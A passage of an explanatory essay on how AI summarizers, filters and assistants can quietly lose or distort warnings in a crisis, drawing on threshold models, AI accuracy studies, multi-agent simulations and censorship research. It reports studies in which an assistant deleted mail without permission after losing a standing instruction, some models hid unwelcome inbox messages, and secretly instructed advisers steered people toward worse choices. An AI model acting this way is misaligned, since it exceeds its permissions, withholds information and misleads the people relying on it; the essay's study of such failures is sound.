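Large crowds are therefore less fragile than Granovetter's example suggests, if they have enough time. Groups of ten remained unpredictable even after 100 rounds because they have fewer people who might bridge a gap by chance. A boat crew or a night shift is closer to ten people than to 100, and a flood may not leave time for 25 rounds of watching one another.

### Twenty volunteers

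Losses also matter when nobody is watching anyone else. Suppose an organizer calls 20 volunteers to fill sandbags and needs at least 12. Each independently gets the message and comes with probability 0.7. On average 14 turn up, and the chance of getting 12 or more is about 89 percent. (It is the sum, for every number k from 12 to 20, of the number of ways to choose k people out of 20, times 0.7 to the power k, times 0.3 to the power 20 − k.)

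If the probability falls to 0.5, perhaps because a filter has begun to block two of every seven messages that would have brought someone, average attendance drops from 14 to 10, a loss of 29 percent. The chance of success drops from 89 percent to about 25 percent. The chance of success can fall this steeply for any job that needs a minimum crew, and a team that normally exceeds the minimum by a small margin is close to the point where it does.

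Even when each of 20 volunteers has a 0.7 chance of turning up, ten or fewer come about one time in twenty, so the organizer could easily blame a single poor turnout on bad luck or a holiday weekend. The volunteers who missed the message won't complain about it. Most of the damage comes from the organizer not knowing about the loss, because calling 30 people instead of 20 would restore the 90 percent chance of getting enough volunteers.

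The calculation assumes that messages fail independently, but they may fail together if one mediator handles them all. Suppose the filter lets nearly every message through on half of all days, so each volunteer comes with probability 0.9, and blocks more on the other days, so the probability is 0.5. Average attendance is still 14, so an organizer who tracked only the average would not notice a problem, but the chance of success is now about 63 percent.

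### Seven ways to distort a message

The discussion so far has covered only messages that either arrive or go missing. An AI mediator can also affect communication in subtler ways, and the table lists rough judgments of what each would harm and who would notice.

| Distortion | What it mainly harms | How easily would people notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Getting reports to people who can act; warning everyone | The recipient doesn't; the sender might, if expecting an answer |
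| Delay | The time left to act; starting together | Only by comparing when the message left and when it arrived |
| Low ranking | Noticing the danger; making a decision in time | Rarely, since the message is in the inbox when anyone checks |
| Different versions for different people | Believing the warning; acting together; correcting errors | Only if two recipients compare what they received |
| Lost deadline or tone of urgency | Acting in time | Only by opening the original |
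| Automatic reply mistaken for a human promise | Deciding whom else to ask | When the person doesn't turn up |
| Too many false alarms | Believing the warning | At once, but people may respond by ignoring real warnings too |

A possible delay can stop a group from acting even when every message arrives. In an example from Morris and Shin, each message arrives either at once or a moment later, and the generals have no synchronized clocks. Each general loses heavily for every second of attacking alone. The first general wants to start a little after the second, to allow for the possible delay, but the second doesn't want to start before the first. No pair of starting times satisfies both, so neither ever attacks.

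A shared clock would solve this, because the message could give a start time, such as 4:30. A flood warning that tells a whole street to leave by 4:30 works the same way. An AI summary that shortens the warning to "residents should evacuate" removes the one detail that would let people move together without talking. Residents would still know about the evacuation, so the summary would look accurate to anyone who checked it against the facts.

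A summary can also make a message sound too urgent. In Abbaschian's invented case of a chain of AI assistants, a minister reads a summary without any hedging and mistakes its bluntness, a side effect of shortening the text, for urgency.

An automatic yes may be worse than no reply. If the sandbag organizer hears from only ten volunteers, the shortage is obvious and there may still be time to phone more people. But suppose four AI assistants also reply yes because their users' calendars show a free evening, while the users themselves are asleep. The organizer counts fourteen volunteers and stops calling, and only ten turn up. The organizer has mistaken four calendar entries for promises. Abbaschian draws on speech-act theory, the study of what people do by saying something, to explain that a listener can hear every word correctly and still mistake what kind of act it is.

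False alarms differ from the rest because everyone notices them, but they can still have a disproportionate effect on a group. If a run of false alarms makes each of the 100 people in the earlier example, with thresholds from 0 to 99, wait for one more person than before, nobody has a threshold of 0 and nobody acts. Macy and Evtushenko describe the extreme case, a group in which every member needs to see just one other person move. Although they are all eager to act, they wait forever unless someone moves by mistake.

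The people who run a mediator may also withhold detail on purpose, for defensible reasons. Sinchaisri and Wang (2026), in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams*, model a firm whose AI system briefs two workers on a project and then relays their reports to each other. The workers and the firm want somewhat different things. Under some conditions, a precise briefing gives the workers a reason to exaggerate, so the firm does better by keeping it vague, and both workers can end up worse off than if they had talked directly without a briefing. The model is about office projects, but something similar could happen between two counties that want the same helicopters and communicate through a state's AI system. The problem matters less among people who share the goal of getting everyone out.

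### What people do in real disasters

The people in these models mostly wait for messages, whereas real people also look for information themselves, if only by looking out of the window. Mileti and Sorensen found that people check a warning and pass it on before acting, and other disaster researchers report much the same. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued against the popular belief that disasters leave people panicked or passive. Survivors generally start helping one another before any official arrives. In *Citizen Communications in Crisis* (2007), Palen and Liu argued that phones and the internet would give people more ways to organize themselves, and that emergency agencies built around central command would struggle to fit in with these efforts.

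This behavior addresses the weakness in the electronic mail game. Lizzi and Joanna's problem disappears if they talk, because in a conversation each can see that the other has understood. Two neighbors standing in the road and looking at the water have common knowledge of the flood within seconds. The apparent dithering after a warning is partly a way of producing that common knowledge.

Improvisation can also make up for lost volunteers. Suppose the filter has cut the volunteers' probability to 0.5, but four passers-by see the sandbags and join in. The organizer now needs only 8 of the original 20, and the chance of success rises from 25 percent to about 87 percent, which undoes nearly all the damage. Passers-by can't help if the job needs a boat license or a key to the pumping station, or if nobody walks past the sandbags.

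Checking a warning uses up some of the time it gave people to act. It works best when the danger is visible, people are awake and their neighbors are close by. The Guadalupe rose in the dark while most people slept, and the improvised phone call that woke the county's emergency coordinator came after the river had flooded Hunt.

The checks also have to bypass the AI mediator that caused the problem. A resident who doubts an AI summary can read the original, phone the sheriff or walk next door. An assistant built on the same model may just repeat the mistake with more confidence. Two neighbors who read the same faulty summary will agree with each other, and each may count the other as an independent source. Experiments need to test whether people in AI-assisted groups do compare notes in this way.

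A warning that never arrives is harder to overcome, because people have nothing to check. The research on confirmation mostly follows people who received some warning or saw some sign of danger. If one person on a street has either, word may well reach the rest, because people tend to pass it on. But if a mediator has stopped the warning for the whole street, and the river is too far away to hear, nobody has a reason to alert their neighbors.

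## What do experiments show about AI standing between people?

Computer scientists and journalists test what AI does to a message, usually without a recipient who has to act on it. Social scientists test how groups act on messages, but the messages usually reach them without AI. Very few studies do both, so conclusions about a crisis have to combine results from the two kinds of research.

### How accurate are AI answers and summaries?

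*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31 percent of answers. Twenty percent had a significant problem with accuracy, and 14 percent lacked context that a non-expert would need.

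The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Two months after the Myanmar earthquake, 47 percent of answers about its death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Analysts at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. On the night of the Guadalupe flood, an assistant that did this might have merged the 3:33 forecast of moderate flooding at Kerrville with the 4:46 forecast of major flooding. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

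Some of these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary messages. The journalists were judging how assistants handled work from the journalists' own employers, and each prompt asked the assistant to use that employer's material where possible. Finding an answer on the web is also harder than shortening a message the model has been given. The products were also improving. The EBU reports that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent in about six months.

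Shortening one text is closer to what a mail program does. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that claimed more than the original, rather than for invented facts. A summary could do this by dropping a number or a limit on who the finding applied to, changing a result from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

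When summarizing texts, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. On a set of medical articles, the odds that an AI summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times the odds for a summary by a human expert. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of overgeneralization.

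A change of tense that looks harmless in a medical abstract can mislead someone choosing a road, because "the bridge was open at 3 a.m." does not mean "the bridge is open." Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and today's models are far more capable. They may still have this problem, since most of the newer models in the study did worse on it than the older ones.

### Apple's false headlines

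In December 2024, an Apple notification summary shown on iPhones under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive, had shot himself. *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) notes that the same feature had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested."

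Two more errors came on a single day in January, according to MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines*. One summary announced Luke Littler as the world darts champion before the final had begun. The other said that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, a garbled version of a story about a Brazilian tennis player. The Netanyahu and Littler errors both presented a possible event as one that had already happened. A summary could make the same error with a message that officials are considering an evacuation.

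That month Apple turned the summaries off for news and entertainment apps. They returned in September 2025 with iOS 26, which warns users about possible errors and labels each news summary as Apple's work. heise's *AI summaries reactivated* noted that the test version still had a problem, because notifications are already short and the software has nothing else to work from. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reported that its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and had noticed none since the feature returned.

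That evidence comes from one person's phone, and the rest of the record consists of complaints. Nobody outside Apple knows how many summaries were right. We can learn more from the episode about how people catch such errors. The BBC knew what it had written, its name was on the mistake, and many readers could send in screenshots. When a phone garbles a text from a neighbor, the neighbor never sees the summary, and the recipient has no reason to doubt it unless they open the original. Such errors could be just as common in private messages without anyone complaining.

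### What happens to instructions in a long thread?

A crisis produces long threads, and an AI model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Assistants that work for hours therefore replace the older part of a conversation with their own summary of it, a step called compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether a user's standing instructions survive compaction.

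Researchers told an assistant built on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, which replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue," and in 30 sessions the assistant deleted mail without permission. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction to wait (37 percent), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8 percent). The sessions combined 20 random starting points with five wordings of "continue," so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials.

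In a larger test, the researchers planted instructions in very long conversations, and the summaries kept 17 percent of them on average. One model's summaries kept as many as 98 percent in one setting and under 7 percent in another. In one of the settings, summaries of conversations a tenth as long kept about 90 percent. A separate program that copied out the instructions and attached them to the summary raised retention above 90 percent in all three kinds of conversation tested.

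In the inbox sessions, the assistant kept the task but lost the condition attached to it. This would be dangerous in a crisis, when many orders have conditions. "Move the campers, but don't use the low bridge" would become "Move the campers," and the result would look like progress because the campers would be moving.

An assistant can also stop before it finishes a task. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on office email, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent stopped partway through sorting an inbox, right after writing that it would continue fetching messages. The run had earned enough points to pass and failed only because the graders treated an unfinished job as disqualifying. Anyone who read the agent's last message would know that something was wrong, but a person who hands over an inbox has usually turned to something else and may not see it.

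Some models seem much more likely than others to hide messages when they have a reason to. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had six models sort an inbox of 20 messages after the models learned that one topic was unwelcome. One model suppressed almost nothing under any instructions, while another suppressed most of the unwelcome messages when its instructions allowed it. No human was relying on the inbox, so the test can't show whether a user would have noticed the missing messages.

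None of these studies counted lost deadlines or lost urgency. The closest figures, on caveats and standing instructions, range from almost no loss to almost total loss. Someone could test this directly and cheaply by running a few hundred real evacuation notices through the summary tools on current phones and mail programs, then counting how many summaries still include where the danger is, what to do and by when.

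### Emergency calls

The best experiment on AI in emergency calls ran on Copenhagen's emergency medical line from September 2018 to the end of 2019. Software listened to about 169,000 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. For each flagged call, a computer decided at random whether the call-taker saw the flag (Blomberg and colleagues, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, 2021).

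Alerting call-takers to possible cardiac arrests made little difference. They recognized 93 percent of real arrests with the alert and 91 percent without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. Yet across all calls, the software alone caught more arrests than call-takers did without its help (85 percent against 78 percent). The problem seems to have arisen when the software passed its alerts to call-takers. Only about one in eight flagged calls was a real arrest, so call-takers had some reason to trust what they heard from the caller over the alert.

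The trial provides less evidence about the opposite danger, that call-takers relax when the software gives no alert. Call-takers who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing or the trial had hidden the alert, so its absence offered little reassurance. In everyday use, no alerts are hidden, so call-takers may well start to rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that the software found nothing. If the software later gets worse at recognizing cardiac arrests, a missed arrest will look the same to them as a call in which the software correctly found nothing.

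Later studies have mostly tested software on recorded calls. *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls* (2023) found that software recognized 63 percent of strokes among calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, compared with 53 percent for call-takers, and raised fewer false alarms. That is promising, but the cardiac arrest software also looked better than people until the two worked together. The public evidence for newer tools that answer non-emergency lines themselves seems to be mainly the drop in call volume that centers report.

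### How groups pass on danger

People who doubt a warning tend to check it with others. Whether that helps depends on what the others know. Shirado, Crawford and Christakis tested this in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (2020). They put 2,480 people into 108 online groups and told one member of each whether a disaster was coming. The rest had to decide whether to pay to evacuate or stay and risk losing more. In some groups, people could signal "safe" or "dangerous" to their network neighbors, and in others each person decided alone.

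The connected groups made fewer unnecessary evacuations. They also made fewer necessary ones, because people who knew nothing kept telling one another that everything was fine. Players responded to how alarming the signals were, regardless of their accuracy.

This weakens the hope that neighbors will make up for a faulty mediator. Suppose a filter removes a tenth of all messages about the river, mostly alarming ones because alarming messages from strangers resemble scams. The reassuring messages still arrive, so when neighbors compare what they received, as they should, the messages agree. The experiment didn't include a filter, though, and its players had only simple signals and little money at stake. People in a real flood can also look at the water themselves.

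AI may also make messages more cheerful. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues asked pairs of strangers to discuss a policy question in a messaging app, with Google's suggested replies available to both partners, one or neither. The suggestions made conversations about 10 percent faster and their language more positive. Partners also rated each other as more cooperative, but they gave lower ratings to anyone they suspected of using the suggestions.

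This is mostly good for a chat about policy, but in the evacuation game, "sounds good" would have been false reassurance. Nobody appears to have combined the two experiments, and current tools write far more fitting replies than the ones Hohenstein's team tested. It would still be useful to know what a phone suggests when someone texts that the road is under water.

Automated players can also help a group. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis had 4,000 people in 230 groups play a game in which each player had to pick a color that none of their neighbors had picked. Groups often got stuck because every player was making the best choice available locally. The researchers replaced three of the 20 players in some groups with simple bots. Bots that held the best-connected positions in the network and chose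 at random 10 percent of the time cut the median time to a solution by 56 percent. The bots' occasional mistakes moved people out of arrangements that were almost right.

So three participants in 20 can change what a whole group achieves if they are in the right places. The experiment showed only improvements. Badly designed bots in the same positions could probably do a good deal of harm, but we can't tell how much from a color game.

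Randomness also helps by spreading out choices, which matters when many people take advice from the same AI. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine AI agents that each had to send a job to one of two services. The first service could complete six jobs and the second could complete two, so if all nine agents chose the first, three of them got nothing. Agents that received the same random number left more capacity unused than agents that each received their own. In two of the models, each service's overall share of the choices was about the same in both conditions, and only the spread within each group differed.

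If nine families ask for the best way out of a valley and nine copies of one model give the same answer, the families all end up at the same bridge. Each answer could be correct by itself, so grading the answers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

### When everyone has an assistant

The simulations in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) are the closest anyone has come to testing a community of personal assistants. AI agents worked on tasks that involved shared resources, under two arrangements. In one, a single agent (the coordinator) acted for everyone. In the other, each simulated user had an agent, and the agents could message one another.

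One setting was a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients phoned during the morning, and each needed an appointment by a deadline, which meant moving another patient's routine visit and rebooking it. A patient's facts came in one call in half of the scenarios and were spread over two to five calls in the rest, much as news of a flood arrives in pieces. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

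| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: separate agents | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83 | 71 | 85 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97 | 93 | 93 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90 | 90 | 70 | 45 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92 | 83 | 76 | 68 |

Missing information explains only part of the gap. In 80 percent of the scattered cases that the Opus 5 team failed, some agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still didn't get an appointment. The team's success over all scenarios rose from 71 to 95 percent, well above the coordinator's 84 percent, when the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on what relatives report and finish the booking before hanging up. The agents were able to do the job but tended to offer a later day or some other alternative.

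In one case of quiet degradation, some GPT-5.6-terra agents kept returning empty replies in a version without messaging between agents, and the test software retired them. Seventy-five later calls reached a retired agent and went unanswered. At least 63 of the 1,045 urgent patients were among the callers, and none of them got an appointment in time. No other model left a call unanswered in this version.

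In another setting, assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had a special request. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, the request was sent to the agent that would place the order, so a delivery receipt would rarely have shown a problem. But when that agent placed the order, the text it was working from included the request in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The group honored the request 19 to 36 percent of the time when it was missing from that text, compared with 56 to 68 percent when it was there.

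The researchers' remedy was to block the order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed cases with this check, 73 percent of the Opus 5 cases and 62 percent of the Sonnet 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46 and 30 percent when they reran them without it. An emergency office could require a similar check before an assistant sends an order or closes a request.

Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. In a setting where researchers' agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. This pattern resembles a crowd of bystanders who each assume that someone else has called for help, although the cause may be different.

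Paliskara and colleagues had no human participants, so nobody could get impatient and phone the clinic again or walk in. They also designed the tasks so that users' wishes conflicted, which fits a shortage of helicopters or shelter beds better than a street evacuation where everyone wants everyone to get out. Instructions that greatly improved one team's results helped another team less.

### Changing minds and withholding messages

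One large experiment suggests that people are hard to influence covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

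The open result fits other research. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 6,923 people that AI beat even championship debaters, mainly by producing more information faster. For politics, Velez and colleagues conclude that the large effects may be rare in practice, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an open argument.

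Their finding is good evidence against the fear that AI mediators could slowly talk a population out of its views without anyone noticing. We learn much less from it about withheld messages. People who have reasons for their opinions on economic policy can resist an argument, but someone who has never heard that the river is rising has no reason to get out of bed.

Covert persuasion barely worked over eight weeks, whereas withholding a single message can work within an hour. An average also doesn't show who was affected. A one-point change in opinion is small when spread over thousands of people, but in Granovetter's crowd of 100, one missed message to the right person kept 99 people from acting.

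Even for steering beliefs, the result may apply mainly to settled opinions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences toward it by up to 38 percentage points on money matters and 20 on emotional ones. At least three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful.

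The most likely reason for the difference is that these people had come for advice and had no firm view to defend. A driver asking an assistant which road is still open is in the same position. The driver can check the advice better than the participants could, because water on the road is visible, but by the time the driver sees it, it may be too late to turn around.

### The missing experiment

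No one seems to have run an experiment in which real people face a shared danger, communicate through AI, and don't know that the AI is losing some of their messages. Chen and colleagues reviewed the nearest research, and they excluded 65 of the 237 studies they read in full because those studies didn't show a clear route from the assistant to a consequence.

The evacuation game would be a good place to start. Researchers could give every player an assistant that summarizes and sorts incoming messages, and divide the groups among four conditions:

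- The assistants pass on everything that matters.
- The assistants quietly drop or bury some of the warnings.
- The channel visibly goes dead partway through.
- The assistants drop warnings, but players also have a plain channel with no AI.

The second and third conditions would test whether a hidden failure does more damage than an obvious one. This is the central claim about mediators, and so far it rests on reasoning. The fourth would test whether people use a backup when they have no sign that they need it. The researchers should record whether the group got out, whether anyone suspected the assistants, and how long it took them to become suspicious.

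The experiment need not be enormous. In the earlier sandbag example, uneven losses cut a group's chance of success from 89 to 63 percent. Detecting a drop that large with 80 percent probability, by the usual statistical standard, would take about 40 groups per condition. With 20 people in each group, the experiment would need 3,200 participants, more than the evacuation experiment had and fewer than the color game. Its main weakness would be that volunteers are awake, paid to pay attention, and half expecting a trick. If they fail to notice that warnings are missing, people asleep beside a river probably would too.

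## What does content moderation show about quiet suppression?

No laboratory experiment has yet tested a group whose warnings quietly go missing, but social media companies have been removing, blocking and demoting people's posts for well over a decade. Software does much of this work, called content moderation, usually alongside paid human reviewers. Content moderation provides the longest record of machines helping to decide which messages people see. The best-studied part of that record comes from China, where the state holds companies responsible for what their users write and can fine or close those that let too much through.

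### Posts that vanished from Chinese websites

Deleted posts are hard to study because they are gone by the time anyone looks. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts before censors could delete them. In the first half of 2011, their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. They collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analyzed a random 127,000 more closely. Censors removed about 13 percent of posts, most of them within a day.

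Online discussion comes in bursts, usually after some event. The researchers found 87 bursts, identified the event behind each, and compared the share of posts removed during the burst with the share removed at other times. When the event involved a protest, a crowd or someone known for organizing them, the share was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst. It was 1 point lower for government policies and 4 points lower for other news. During the protest-related bursts, censors removed posts that praised the government as well as posts that attacked it. They left up much bitter criticism on other subjects.

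Two of the heavily censored topics were arguably emergencies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province. Many moderators in any country would have deleted posts spreading that rumor. But censors also removed posts from Jiangsu province saying that lead from battery factories had made children ill, that hospitals would not release the test results, and that villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers. A rule against posts that bring people together will remove many warnings, because warnings are often meant to get people to act together.

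This method missed anything that a website stopped before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the same researchers therefore opened two accounts on each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts written by their team. Each account submitted one post supporting the government and one opposing it, about different events, only one of which involved collective action. The researchers randomized which post was about collective action, the order of the posts and the specific events. Posts about collective action were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to disappear than posts about other events. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no clear difference.

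The software on these sites was much worse than the human censors at picking out posts about collective action. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, and they held 40 percent of everything the team submitted. Of the held posts, 63 percent never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were lost this way. The automatic review seemed to work by matching keywords. It held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticized it, presumably because praise for a campaign against corruption contains the word "corruption" as often as a complaint does.

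To learn how censors worked, King and colleagues set up their own social media site and asked the software supplier's support staff for advice. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. At the time, only a person could reliably separate posts about riots in the town of Zengcheng from posts about its lychee harvest. A language model can now do this for every message, including private ones that no company could afford to pay people to read. This has probably made selective suppression much cheaper.

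Both studies are strong evidence of what censors remove, but weaker evidence about quiet degradation, because much of this censorship was visible. Deleted pages often carried a notice, sometimes with cartoon police officers, and writers usually got a message when a site held their post. Neither study measured whether the deletions kept anyone at home.

### Friction

*Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), a dissertation, examines the effects of censorship. Friction is censorship through inconvenience. In an interview with the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018), Roberts cited slowed websites, deleted posts and rearranged search results as examples. Anyone who takes enough trouble can still find the information. Friction works because most people don't take the trouble, and many don't notice that anyone has made the information harder to reach.

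Google's decline in China shows both. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results, and the government responded by blocking about three quarters of requests to Gmail. Many of the young people Roberts interviewed had switched to Chinese services without realizing that the government was causing the slowness. A minority knew and kept using Google in defiance. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Friction can't explain all of that decline, since a large Chinese phone company had also dropped Google search and a local rival was already strong.

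An experiment in the dissertation comes close to comparing a loud failure with a quiet one. Participants browsed blog posts, and for some participants a link led to an error page like those that replace deleted posts. Two-thirds of the people who saw the page concluded that the government had censored the post. Seeing it made people more likely to choose another post on the same topic. The effect was strongest among those who suspected censorship, and was not statistically significant among those who blamed a technical error or the blogger. The comparison isn't perfect, because people quick to suspect censorship may have been more curious about politics to begin with.

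Only 8 percent of participants often used software to get past China's national firewall, and most of the others said doing so was "too annoying." In a 2015 survey of city residents, described in a summary of Roberts's book *Censored*, 5 percent had ever gotten past the firewall.

Delays in censorship also matter. Between 2011 and 2013, 120 Tibetans set themselves on fire in protest, and censors removed about 80 percent of the posts about these events. Fewer censors work on weekends, and Roberts found that weekend events led to more posts than weekday ones, after allowing for the protester's age, whether the protester was a monk, and how recently the last such protest had happened. People may have more time to write on weekends. But free time doesn't easily explain why, during two environmental protests in 2012, people in a city wrote fewer new posts the day after censors removed a larger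 share of the city's posts.

Readers who find little about a protest can't tell whether censors removed the posts or nobody cares. In Granovetter's model of crowds, each person waits until enough others have acted, so that uncertainty could keep people at home. A government that shuts off the whole internet loses this advantage because everyone knows why the news has stopped.

Spam folders and AI summaries also create friction, even though nobody designed them to suppress anything. The original message is still one tap away, and that tap may not deter many people. Google's own research, which Roberts cites, found that slowing searches by 0.4 seconds reduced their number by only 0.44 percent. Having a reason to open a message matters more than the effort of opening it.

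This is also why friction tends to fail in a crisis. People who badly want news will put up with slow connections and awkward software, a weakness that Roberts calls an "Achilles heel," according to Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) describes how many people learned to get past the firewall when China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, and how some went on to read other banned websites. But those users noticed the block because they used Instagram every day. People would probably turn to their phones if a mail program stopped working in a flood, but if it hid a single warning from an unfamiliar sender, they would not know that anything was missing.

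### Blocked words about a new virus

WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, has more than a billion monthly users. It carries conversations between friends and colleagues, so it is more like an inbox than a public website is. In *Censored Contagion*, Ruan, Knockel and Crete-Nishihata (2020) tested which messages WeChat blocked during the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. They set up a group chat with one account registered to a Chinese phone number and two registered to Canadian numbers, then used a script to send the text of news articles from one of the Canadian accounts. Whenever an article failed to reach the Chinese account, they cut it down to the smallest set of words that still triggered the block.

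Between January 1 and February 15, 2020, Citizen Lab researchers found 516 blocked combinations of words about the virus. Most concerned China's leaders, government policy, or politics in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Another 23 were factual, mostly taken from articles that people in mainland China could read. One of these was "Wuhan," "happens," "people-to-people transmission" and "virus." Another combination, which the researchers classed as a neutral reference to policy, paired the US Centers for Disease Control with "coronavirus." *Censored Contagion II* (2020) reports that daily tests had found 2,174 blocked terms by mid-May, including references to case numbers and protective equipment.

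WeChat blocked a message only if it contained every part of a forbidden combination, so "Stay home, people are sick" would probably have gotten through. Naming the disease, the city, how the virus spread and which agency had said so helps people believe a warning, but it also made a message more likely to contain a forbidden combination. However, the tests used whole news articles, which are far longer than most chat messages, so they don't measure what share of ordinary messages WeChat blocked.

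Senders had little chance of finding out that a message had been blocked. Researchers at the same Toronto laboratory had reported in 2016 that WeChat no longer notified users when this happened. A doctor whose colleagues didn't reply might have assumed they were busy.

Some blocking began weeks before officials publicly disclosed, around January 20, 2020, that the virus could pass from person to person. On December 30, 2019, the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang and other doctors in Wuhan warned colleagues about the new illness in WeChat groups. The next day, the live-streaming service YY added 45 terms to its list of banned words, including "unknown Wuhan pneumonia." In February, YY removed five of the terms, including "pneumonia patient." Ruan and colleagues suggest that YY's operators may have found these terms too broad because they interrupted many harmless conversations.

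Ruan and colleagues argue that such blocking could endanger people's health, which is plausible, but they did not measure any harm. Li's warning got through WeChat, and the police silenced him. It would be very difficult to separate the effect of the filter from that of threats and official secrecy. The study also found only seven blocked combinations about petitions and protest, which seems to conflict with the earlier research on collective action. The most likely reason is that the script mostly sent news articles, many of them from state media, and these rarely call for petitions.

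### Facebook's errors and side effects

On March 17, 2020, as schools in the United States were closing, Facebook users complained that they couldn't post links to news about the closures. The company blamed a fault in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites, according to the South China Morning Post's *Facebook says bug in anti-spam system mistook legitimate news stories* (2020). It restored the posts the same day. Facebook had reportedly just sent its human moderators home because of the pandemic, but it denied any connection, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020).

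Users caught this fault quickly because they could see that their own posts were gone and could complain publicly. The recorded harm is the temporary loss of useful posts. Nobody seems to have shown that a family missed news of a school closure because of it. If a mail filter made the same mistake with a school's email, the message would land in a spam folder, and the school would see no sign of a problem to complain about.

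In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia because of a proposed law that would make it pay publishers. The block also emptied the pages of the national weather bureau, several health departments and Western Australia's fire and emergency service. The weather bureau's page had more than 909,000 followers. That day's forecast included catastrophic fire danger in parts of Western Australia and flooding rain in far north Queensland, The New Daily (2021) reported.

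The agencies noticed almost at once. iTnews (2021) quoted health departments telling their Twitter followers that Facebook had blocked them. InDaily Queensland's *Facebook condemned for shock shutdown as it begins collateral damage clean-up* (2021) reports that Facebook restored the main health, fire and weather pages around noon, while some government and charity pages stayed blank for longer. The established harm is that the main pages were blank for a morning on a dangerous day. The weather bureau sent people to its website, app and Twitter, and there is no clear evidence that anyone missed a warning.

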